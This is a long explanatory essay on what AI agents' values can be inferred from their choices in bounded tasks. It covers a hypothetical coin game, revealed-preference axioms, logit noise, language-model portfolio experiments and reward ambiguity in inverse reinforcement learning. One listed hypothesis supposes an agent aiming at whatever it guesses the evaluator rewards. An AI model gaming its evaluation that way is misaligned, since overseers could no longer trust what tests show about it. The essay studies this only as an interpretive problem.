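# Inferring AI agents' values from their behaviour in bounded tasks, and the limits of revealed preference

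## What is being inferred when an agent's choices are read as its values?

Researchers who want to know what an AI system values usually start from what it does. They put the system into a game, a test or a simulated workplace and record which of several available actions it picks. Economists have long studied consumers in the same way. A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to an agent because of what it chooses when alternatives are available. For example, a shopper who takes an apple when an orange is also on offer reveals a preference for the apple. AI systems typically make these choices inside a bounded task, which has a set goal, a limited range of actions and an end. The values that people worry about are supposed to operate outside such tasks too, so inferring them requires generalizing beyond the task.

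Most of these systems are language-model agents. A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when developers run it in a loop with tools that turn some of its text into actions, such as a search, an email or a move in a game. The prompt is the text the model receives before it acts, including standing instructions, a user's request and often a record of what has happened so far. Post-training comes after the model has learned to predict text in general. In this stage, developers adjust it with examples, ratings and scores until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. Post-training and the prompt together set the model's persona, the character it presents, which may be a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless merchant in the next. A sandbox is a computing environment built to contain the effects of whatever the agent does.

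### The coin game

In a hypothetical case, a researcher puts a language-model agent into a simulated trading game with one other player and instructs it to finish with the most coins, which are worthless once the game ends. In every round the agent can either trade, which leaves both players slightly richer, or take coins from the other player, which earns it more. It takes coins in 90 of the 100 rounds and trades in the other 10.

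Why did it take the coins? At least five explanations fit:

1. It wants resources, in this game and everywhere else.
2. It wants to win, and coins are how one wins here.
3. It does what the instruction says, and would have given coins away just as readily.
4. It aims at what it thinks the evaluator rewards, and guesses that this is a high score.
5. It continues a character. The prompt suggests a hard-nosed trader, and the model produces what such a trader would do next.

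More than one of these can be true at once, and they have very different consequences when the agent moves from the game to managing a company's accounts. They also don't divide neatly into "has a lasting goal" and "has none", since an agent that follows instructions in every task it meets arguably has a lasting goal too, although that goal is compliance rather than anything about coins.

An agent makes a choice when it picks one of the options open to it. A preference is a comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". A goal is a state of affairs that the agent directs its actions towards. A task-bound goal is one the agent pursues only during a given activity, while a lasting goal guides it across activities, including those where nobody has set that goal. A value is a standard, such as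 fairness or honesty, that the agent uses to judge things as better or worse. The agent can also use it to form preferences about options it has never encountered.

We observe only an agent's choices, and even inferring preferences from them takes some interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so she is evaluating the result rather than the goods. Similarly, "the agent prefers coins to trading" doesn't specify what the agent wants the coins for.

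### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who has watched the coin game might go on to assert any of the following:

1. The as-if claim: in this game, the agent acts as if it had the goal of getting coins.
2. The disposition claim: it is disposed to act this way in similar tasks.
3. The explanation claim: the goal explains the behaviour.
4. The lasting-goal claim: the agent holds the goal beyond the task.

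The 100 rounds are nearly enough to support the as-if claim, but an observer can always fit a goal to behaviour after the fact. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to remain there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true every time. Dennett rejects the attribution because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and tailored its desires to match, so we gain no new predictive power. The coin-getting goal should therefore improve prediction, for instance by letting an observer who has seen only the first 50 rounds predict rounds 51 to 100.

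The claim that the agent has a disposition to get coins needs evidence from other games. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists four things researchers can vary in a language model's setup: its weights (the numbers set by training) together with its standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. In the coin game, a researcher might reword the rules, swap the order of the two options, or add a history in which the other player stole first. If listing "trade" first reduces taking from 90 rounds to 15, the agent never had much of a disposition to get coins.

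Even if the behaviour survives all of that, twenty games whose prompts all contain the instruction to finish with the most coins can't distinguish an agent that wants resources from one that follows instructions. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would pick the larger apple at home chooses the medium one from a large, a medium and a small. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples yields both choices, but they make sense if the guest is being polite, seeking approval or acting on some complicated preference about apples in particular company. The choices alone can't settle which. Dietrich and List argue that one explanation can still be correct, and that observers can identify it by also using new choice situations, verbal reports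 and other psychological data. The explanation claim needs this wider evidence. In the coin game, one simple addition is to instruct the agent to finish with the fewest coins. If it then starts giving them away, a general desire for resources looks like a poor explanation, but the agent could still be trying to win, follow instructions or please the evaluator.

An explanation of an agent's choices can also be correct only within the game. People adopt goals for the length of a game and drop them afterwards, and an agent might truly aim at coins until round 100 and be indifferent to them from then on. Evidence for the claim that the agent has a lasting goal has to come from settings where nobody has asked for coins, preferably where getting them means giving up something else it would otherwise pursue. Worries about AI agents' values are mostly about this claim, and the 100 rounds provide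 the least evidence about it.

### Three readings of "preference"

How much an observer asserts also depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. On this view, a preference is a summary of choices. Under the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent picks X from some set that also contains Y. Applied strictly to the coin game, this rule oddly counts the agent as indifferent. The agent took coins when it could have traded, and in ten rounds it traded when it could have taken coins, so each option is at least as good as the other.

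Researchers get around this by letting choices be noisy. The usual model in machine learning, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice $c$ depend on its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $U$ is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number such that the agent's choices tend to favour higher numbers, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random. If the agent picks one of two options 90% of the time, the ratio of the probabilities is 9, so $\beta$ times the difference in expected utility equals $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The choices determine only that product, so a strong preference acted on unreliably can produce the same split as a weak preference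 acted on reliably.

An observer who reads preferences this way can describe an AI system's choices compactly without making any claim about its internal workings. Most economists have not fully adopted Samuelson's view, but some still defend a strict version of it. Gul and Pesendorfer, whose 2008 case for "mindless economics" is the main target of Dietrich and List's criticism, hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Even on that view, "it wants coins" and "it follows instructions" are different theories of the agent, because they predict different choices once the instruction changes. A strict behaviourist therefore has as much reason as anyone to observe the agent outside the game.

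On a rival reading, a preference is an inner state that causes choices. Dietrich and List, who defend this reading, point out that people often confuse the thesis that choices are our only evidence of preferences with the thesis that there is nothing to a preference beyond choices. One can accept the first and reject the second, just as an archaeologist who has only pots and broken tools to study can still form theories about how people lived. The role a state plays in motivating action makes it a preference, or at least indicates that it is one. Dietrich and List set aside what having a preference feels like, so the reading can be applied to AI systems without any view about consciousness. An observer who says that an agent prefers coins is claiming that some state in the agent moves it towards coins, and that altering that state would change its choices. Not all defenders of inner states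 would accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which machines, like plants and institutions, lack states of mind, although an observer may still interpret their behaviour as choice.

Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede report an argument by Goldstein and Levinstein that this access is "perfect" and compensates for having thinner behavioural evidence than we have about humans, but Friedman and Duede doubt that it compensates enough. One of their examples is the difference between believing a proposition and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Belief is stable across contexts and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal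 activity, and Friedman and Duede argue that present probes are too coarse to distinguish the two. Goals seem likely to present the same difficulty. A probe might find a state in the coin-game agent that marks coins as worth getting, without showing whether the agent has that goal only in the game or in every context. Researchers would have to observe the agent in other contexts to find out.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two, that a preference is part of a pattern that makes behaviour predictable. The central example in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) is a chess computer too complex for even its designers to predict from its program. Its opponent can predict it better by working out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and the information the machine has about the position. The predictions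 are the same whether one calls those goals desires or gives them a more cautious name. An observer is free to adopt this approach or not, but Dennett insisted ten years later that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. An observer of the coin-game agent can therefore claim to have found a real pattern, which further play could refute, without claiming anything about the mechanism that produces it.

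It is hard to say what the pattern is about. Dennett noticed that one could disconnect a thermostat from its boiler and attach it to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the water level or the speed. Its states are about temperature only because of what it is connected to. If it had more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations would fit. A language model has many such connections, but the coin game uses very few of them, so the same moves would fit an agent that wanted coins, points or praise. This ambiguity hardly matters for the chess computer, which only plays chess, but a language-model agent may go on to manage someone's email, and that is the behaviour we wanted to predict.

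### What preferences leave out of values

Even an exact list of an agent's preferences across many settings may not amount to its values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that for human beings it would not. Formally, a preference is an ordering of two options. The word can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement that one option is better all things considered, but none of these senses includes the reason for the preference. Philosophers call values such as health, beauty and helpfulness thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from such concepts, so an observer who knows only the orderings will struggle to predict how people would rank an option nobody has tried yet.

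Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions. The person evaluates the options under several concepts separately, commensurates (weighs the results against each other), and then decides. The weighing can fail, as when someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal either, which a single utility number for each option can't represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticize AI researchers for using "reward" for preferences, goals, intentions, desires and values alike. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of current post-training, where developers fit models to people's preferences between outputs and treat the result as alignment with human values.

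The three-stage model describes people, and it is an open question whether a language model's choices come about in any similar way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models pick up much of the meaning of evaluative words from text, but an agent could use the word "unfair" correctly without being guided by fairness. They also grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that learning a reward function can be suitable in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

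The coin game is a narrow task of that kind, which makes it hard to infer an agent's values from it. Under the instruction, only coins count. An agent that cares about fairness but has accepted the scoring would take coins, and so would an agent that never considered fairness. The ten rounds of trading might reflect a concern for fairness, or they might be noise. To learn how the agent weighs coins against fair dealing, a researcher would need to observe it in a setting where nobody had fixed the relative value of the two in advance.

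## When do choices fit a utility function, and what does the fit show?

The coin game offers the same two options in every round, so even 100 rounds can't show whether the agent's choices are consistent with each other. Economists test for consistency by varying prices. For example, a researcher could give the agent 10 tokens each round to spend on coins for itself and coins for the other player, and change the prices between rounds. The researcher could then check whether a single utility function accounts for all the purchases.

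### Revealed-preference axioms and Afriat's theorem

Let $\mathbf{p}^t$ be the prices in round $t$ and $\mathbf{x}^t$ the bundle the agent buys, so that it spends $\mathbf{p}^t\cdot\mathbf{x}^t$. If some other bundle $\mathbf{y}$ would have cost no more, the agent could have had $\mathbf{y}$ and passed it up. Economists then say that it reveals a preference for $\mathbf{x}^t$ over $\mathbf{y}$, and write $R$ for this relation:

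$$\mathbf{x}^t \, R \, \mathbf{y} \quad \text{if} \quad \mathbf{p}^t\cdot\mathbf{x}^t \geq \mathbf{p}^t\cdot\mathbf{y}$$

If $\mathbf{y}$ would have cost strictly less than what the agent chose, the preference is strict and is written $P$. The agent could have bought $\mathbf{y}$ and spent the leftover money on a little more of something, so if more is better, $\mathbf{y}$ can't be as good as what it chose.

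The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids an agent from preferring each of two different bundles to the other. In symbols, if $\mathbf{x}^t R\, \mathbf{x}^s$ and $\mathbf{x}^t \neq \mathbf{x}^s$, then not $\mathbf{x}^s R\, \mathbf{x}^t$. This only compares purchases two at a time. With three or more goods, an agent can satisfy it and still go round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The generalised axiom (GARP) forbids circles of any length that contain a strict preference. There must be no sequence of purchases with

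$$\mathbf{x}^{t_1} R\, \mathbf{x}^{t_2} R \cdots R\, \mathbf{x}^{t_K} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{x}^{t_K} P\, \mathbf{x}^{t_1}$$

GARP rules out only circles with a strict link, so an agent that is indifferent between two bundles may buy either.

An agent that maximises a utility function in which more is better has to satisfy GARP, since otherwise the utility of $\mathbf{x}^{t_1}$ would be greater than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the agent could afford. Another equivalent condition is that there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of rounds $s$ and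 $t$,

$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, \mathbf{p}^t\cdot(\mathbf{x}^s - \mathbf{x}^t)$$

A computer can search for these numbers by linear programming. If it finds them, the choices fit the utility function $U(\mathbf{x}) = \min_t \left[u^t + \lambda^t\, \mathbf{p}^t\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}^t)\right]$.

Some choices fit no utility function in which more is better. Suppose an agent has 10 tokens to spend on coins for itself and for another player, and always spends them all. When its own coins cost 1 token each and the other player's cost 2, it buys 2 for itself and 4 for the other player, or (2, 4). The bundle (4, 2) would have cost only 8 tokens, so the agent strictly prefers (2, 4). When the prices are swapped, it buys (4, 2). This time (2, 4) would have cost only 8 tokens, so the agent strictly prefers (4, 2), which contradicts its first choice.

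Afriat also proposed a measure of how bad such a contradiction is. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, the agent counts as preferring $\mathbf{x}^t$ to $\mathbf{y}$ only if $\mathbf{y}$ would have cost at most $e$ times what the agent spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest $e$ (strictly, the supremum) at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle would have cost 8 of the agent's 10 tokens. The contradiction remains for any $e$ above 0.8, but at 0.8 both strict preferences become ties, so the index is 0.8. On the usual interpretation, the agent wasted up to 20% of its budget in each round.

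Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990) analysed purchases by 38 long-term patients at a state hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), with efficiency indices from 0.81 to 0.99. Varian concluded that the patients came very close to maximising a utility function.

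Even a perfect score leaves much about the agent's values undetermined. Suppose the agent cares only about its own coins. It buys (10, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 0) at prices (2, 1), and it passes. But an agent that values each of the other player's coins at 40% of one of its own would make the same purchases, because at these prices it values what a token buys for itself more than what the token buys for the other player.

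### How easily random behaviour passes

A high score is evidence of stable preferences only if an agent without them would probably have scored badly. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this by simulating random purchases on the same budgets. The share that fail the test is its power against random behaviour.

The two budget lines above cross where the agent buys 10/3 coins of each kind. A third of each line lies inside the other budget, and the choices contradict each other only if both purchases fall in those stretches. An agent that picks a random point on each line therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and passes eight times out of nine. If the researcher keeps prices fixed and raises the allowance every round, the lines never cross and the agent can't fail, because any bundle it buys with a larger allowance was unaffordable with a smaller one.

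Forced choices, in which the agent must pick one of a few options, have the same problem. If a researcher asks once about each pair among three options, there are eight possible patterns of answers and only two are circular, so an agent that chooses at random looks transitive 75% of the time. With ten options and 45 comparisons, the chance that its answers contain no circle is about one in ten million. Researchers who report that an agent is consistent should therefore report how often a random chooser would be consistent on the same questions.

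### Noisy choices

GARP treats a single slip in the same way as a deep inconsistency, apart from the efficiency index. When an agent faces the same options many times and doesn't always choose the same one, researchers usually model the probabilities instead. In a random utility model, each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$ plus some noise $\varepsilon_i$, and the agent picks whichever total is highest at that moment:

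$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tau$ sets the size of the noise. In Thurstone's model the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent across options, so with two options

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_a - u_b}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, the result is the logit formula:

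$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with $\beta = 1/\tau$. For two options it is also the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a strength $w_i = \exp(u_i/\tau)$ and $a$ beats $b$ with probability $w_a/(w_a + w_b)$.

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can fail in ways that a GARP test would not detect. Suppose an agent picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds (9 × 9 = 81) and predicts that the agent will pick A over C 98.8% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%. If the agent picks A over C only 60% of the time, neither model fits, even though the agent's majority choices contain no cycle.

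As in the coin game, choices can't separate the strength of a preference from the size of the noise, because multiplying every utility and $\tau$ by 3 leaves every probability the same. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities the same, because the constant cancels. Both operations leave the ratios between utility differences unchanged. If the step from C to B is worth twice the step from B to A, that is true on any scale. Choices can therefore show the rate at which an agent trades one thing for another, but not how much it cares about either.

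### Language models choosing between portfolios

The logit model is an assumption about unobserved noise when applied to people, but researchers can observe how a language model draws its answers. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for each possible next token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure for drawing a token from these scores is exactly the logit formula, where $u_i$ is now the logit and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting the user often controls. If a model has to answer with the single token "A" or "B", sampling its answer is mathematically equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the highest total.

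The scale problem is also easier to see when the temperature is known. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 75% of the time at temperature 2 and 98.8% of the time at temperature 0.5. The model appears more or less decisive even though its weights are unchanged.

The equivalence holds for every token a model produces, including its choice between "the" and "a", so it isn't evidence that logits measure preferences. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test whether the logits are consistent. They gave twelve models a choice between two annual financial portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). For the seven models with public weights, they read the logits directly. For most tests of the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked each question many times and counted the answers.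 They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias towards a label or position.

They computed six scores, each running from 0 to 1:

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers only with the permitted labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
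| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is the more likely choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs don't form circles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio worse than both leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

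The models did very well on the scores concerning return and risk, but often badly on those concerning presentation. Given two identical portfolios, several models put nearly all their probability on one label. Gemma 4 (31B) had the lowest independence score, 0.122. On a single menu, that score would mean that an obviously inferior third option had changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold.

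Buchanan and Foster argue that a model's preference for a position is harmless because two identical portfolios lead to the same allocation whichever label the model picks, but their appendix suggests that position also affects choices between different portfolios. For the open-weight models, they counted how often a model picked the same position after the portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that required trading return against risk, and in 42% of those where the estimated utilities were equal. These are the cases where we most need a preference to explain the choice. The near-perfect transitivity scores also come from answers averaged over both orders, while an agent at work sees its options in only one order.

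To estimate how each model trades return against risk, they fitted the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\beta$ now stands for risk aversion. Estimates of $\beta$ ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B), so every model was risk averse. To see what the difference means, take a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation. The two are equally good at $\beta \approx 0.0043$. Qwen's estimate favours the riskier one and Ministral's the safer one.

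Wording could matter more than the choice of model. When Buchanan and Foster put the same information into a compact table, the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell by a factor of sixty, from 0.0091 to 0.00015, making the model nearly indifferent to risk. The estimate for Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings. Reasoning did not reliably help either. When four models were asked to explain themselves before answering, all four became more likely to choose an option because of its position.

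They also tested the method by training copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if $\beta$ were 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimating $\beta$ from menus outside the training set. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The procedure can evidently recover a trade-off that a model has been trained to make, at least on the kind of task used in that training.

It is less clear that the untrained models' trade-offs are preferences about money. A model could get perfect scores for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity by always picking the portfolio with the highest ratio of return to risk, a rule it might have learned from finance textbooks. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that models' written reasoning in economic games often drew on the economics literature. They warn that a model that recognises a problem may act more like an economics student than a participant.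 More capable models might well be more consistent in this way, partly because they would know better how a consistent investor behaves.

### When are two options the same?

To apply GARP or any of the six diagnostics, a researcher must know which options count as the same. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds several, but takes nothing when only one is left. If the apple counts as the same option in both cases, the guest has chosen an apple over nothing and then nothing over an apple, which violates the weak axiom.

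The violation goes away if we describe the options as the guest would. Taking an apple and leaving some for others is a different act from taking the last one, and a guest who likes apples but dislikes being greedy can have stable preferences between those acts. Similarly, the agent that bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) bought more of whichever player's coins were more expensive both times. If that was its aim, then "four coins at two tokens each" and "four coins at one token each" are different goods to it, and its purchases don't conflict.

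This affects how to read experiments on language models. Cook and colleagues asked models to divide a sum between themselves and another party. Most offered close to half, but moved towards keeping more when the prompt hid the social setting, such as by presenting the decision as a currency exchange. The models were inconsistent if the options are just amounts of money, but they may have been as consistent as Sen's guest if sharing with someone and exchanging currency are different acts. We can't tell from the amounts chosen which description is right.

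Buchanan and Foster's division between economic content and irrelevant features also depends on a description. They count return and risk as content and position as irrelevant, but an agent that wanted the option labelled A would still formally be a consistent maximiser. We reject that description because it is hard to think of any reason to want an option for its label, and because someone who delegates investments to the model has no use for such a preference. Those are good reasons, but they come from our views about what is worth wanting and what the agent is for, not from a test of consistency.

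### Does everything maximise something?

Any behaviour fits some utility function if we can describe the options as finely as we like. In the original coin game, for example, we can treat each complete history of the game as an option, then assign utility 1 to the exact sequence of moves the agent made and 0 to every other sequence. The agent then counts as having maximised its utility perfectly, and the same method works for an agent that decided each round by flipping a coin. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function also fits any set of purchases, since an agent that is indifferent to everything might buy anything.

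GARP constrains choices only because economists make two assumptions. They assume that more is better, which excludes a constant utility function, and they treat a bundle as the same bundle whatever its price and whenever the agent buys it. Without such restrictions, we learn nothing about an agent by saying that it "has a utility function".

A utility function is still informative if it is simple and predicts new choices. The function built from the complete history meets neither condition, because it takes as much information to write down as the record itself and makes no prediction about a new game. Dennett made the same objection to describing a lectern as desiring to stay where it is.

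Buchanan and Foster's results allow a more demanding test, because their function has only two adjustable numbers, risk aversion and the scale that converts utility into logits. They estimated it on menus selected for statistical efficiency and again on a random sample of menus. For all seven open-weight models, the estimate of risk aversion changed by about 12% or less, which would be unlikely if the models had no stable way of trading return against risk. But the fit got worse, with the share of variation explained falling from 0.89–0.98 to 0.48–0.71. And for Llama 3.1 (8B), as the compact table showed, the trade-off didn't hold when the wording changed. How well the reply succeeds therefore depends on the model and the kind of new choice. Gemma 4's risk aversion looks like a real disposition within this task, but Llama's seems to depend partly on one particular prompt.

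Even a simple rule that predicts new choices may not describe a preference. "Pick the first option" is simpler than any function of return and risk, and it predicts some new choices, as does "pick the highest ratio of return to risk". Choices also depend on what the agent believes about its options, so a simple function might reflect its beliefs as much as its wants. A good fit on new choices is evidence that the agent acts as if it had a certain goal and, if those choices are varied enough, that it is disposed to act that way, but it doesn't establish that the goal explains the choices.

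To help explain a model's choices, a researcher can look for menus where the rival rules disagree. Take a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation. The safer portfolio scores higher under the ratio rule, by 0.5 to 0.4. The riskier one scores higher under the quadratic utility function with $\beta = 0.0045$, by about 7.3 to 4.4. A model's choice between them is evidence against one of the two rules, which menus where the rules agree cannot provide, however many are used.

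## Why can different goals produce the same behaviour?

A researcher can test two explanations of an agent's choices by finding a case where they predict different actions, but some pairs of goals lead to the same action in every case. Researchers have studied such pairs most closely in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent might take, and trains the agent to maximise the total. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher estimates the reward function from the agent's behaviour.

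Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They took an agent's policy, which specifies what it does in every state, assumed it was optimal, and worked out all the reward functions that would make it so. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because every policy then earns the same total, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases.

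Ng and Russell therefore needed another rule for choosing among the candidate reward functions. They looked for those under which the observed policy beats other policies by a wide margin. They also added a penalty to favour rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules select a simple reward function, but the behaviour doesn't show that the agent's own is simple.

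### Potential shaping

It is easy to dismiss the zero reward, since an agent with no preferences would be unlikely to behave so systematically. Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious set of alternatives in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Let $s$ be the state the agent leaves and $s'$ the state it reaches. Potential shaping replaces the reward $R$ for that step with

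$$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number and is zero where the game ends.

Take a game with three states: a start, a mine, and a market where the game ends. From the start, the agent can go straight to the market and earn 4 points, or go to the mine and earn 0. At the mine, it can wait and earn 0, or carry ore to the market and earn 10. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ be 10 at the mine and 0 in the other two states.

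| Move | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start to market | 4 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |
| Start to mine | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Wait at the mine | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Mine to market | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Going to the market via the mine is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under $R$, and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under $R'$. Going straight to the market is worth 4 under both, and waiting one round at the mine reduces the value of the longer trip to 8.1 under both. The best policy under either function is therefore to go to the mine and leave for the market at once. An observer who attributed $R$ to the agent would say that it wants to sell ore, while one who attributed $R'$ would say that it wants to reach the mine and moves on because it loses a point for each round it stays.

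The totals agree because the added terms cancel. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi$ when it arrives in a state and loses $\Phi$ when it leaves one step later, but that loss is discounted by the same factor $\gamma$. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

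### What each kind of data leaves open

More data of the same kind would not distinguish $R$ from $R'$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of the reward function remains undetermined given unlimited data of various kinds about one environment.

| Unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
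|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the rewards for unreachable steps |
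| Error-free comparisons of complete histories | At least the same as for noisy comparisons, and also the scale of the rewards |

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goals than a perfect one, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But potential shaping doesn't change how much each mistake reduces the expected return, so $R$ and $R'$ predict the same error rates. Chance outcomes add more ambiguity. If an action leads to each of two squares half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 for those squares are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5 because both average 5, although the averages would differ if the odds changed.

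When a person, or perhaps a model, judges which of two examples of behaviour is better, noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. If the judge errs more often when the two are close in value, the error rate measures the difference between them, while an error-free judge reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form. They also assume that the noise level $\beta$ is known, which avoids the problem that choices alone can't distinguish a strong preference from a reliable judge.

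In the mine example, knowing which of two moves the agent prefers would show whether its reward function is $R$ or $R'$. Under $R$, carrying ore from the mine to the market earns 10 and walking from the start to the mine earns 0. Under $R'$, the same moves earn 0 and 9. But the agent never chooses between them while playing, because they begin in different places. A researcher would have to describe the moves and ask the agent which it prefers, and the answer would be a stated preference rather than a revealed one.

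How much this ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants a good policy for the same environment can use any reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Whether the agent likes mines or sales doesn't matter for copying its route, but it matters much more for working out what the agent values.

### Rational agents and their opposites

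All of these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or errs in a way the researcher already knows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent with a policy.

They grant the observer complete knowledge of the policy, $\pi$, so that watching for longer would add nothing. They then divide the agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases:

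$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and has to recover both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$.

An especially awkward alternative comes from reversing both parts. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

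$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A rational agent that wants points will go to the mine and carry ore to the market. So will an anti-rational agent that hates points, because it always chooses the actions that serve its goal worst. The two always behave the same way, although anyone who wanted to help them would have to help the first get points and the second avoid them.

One naturally wants to reject the anti-rational agent as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argue that this doesn't help:

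1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs $\pi$. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
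3. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed version of the correct pair is about as simple as the correct one.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the policy, because it also has to record which actions are mistakes and how large they are.

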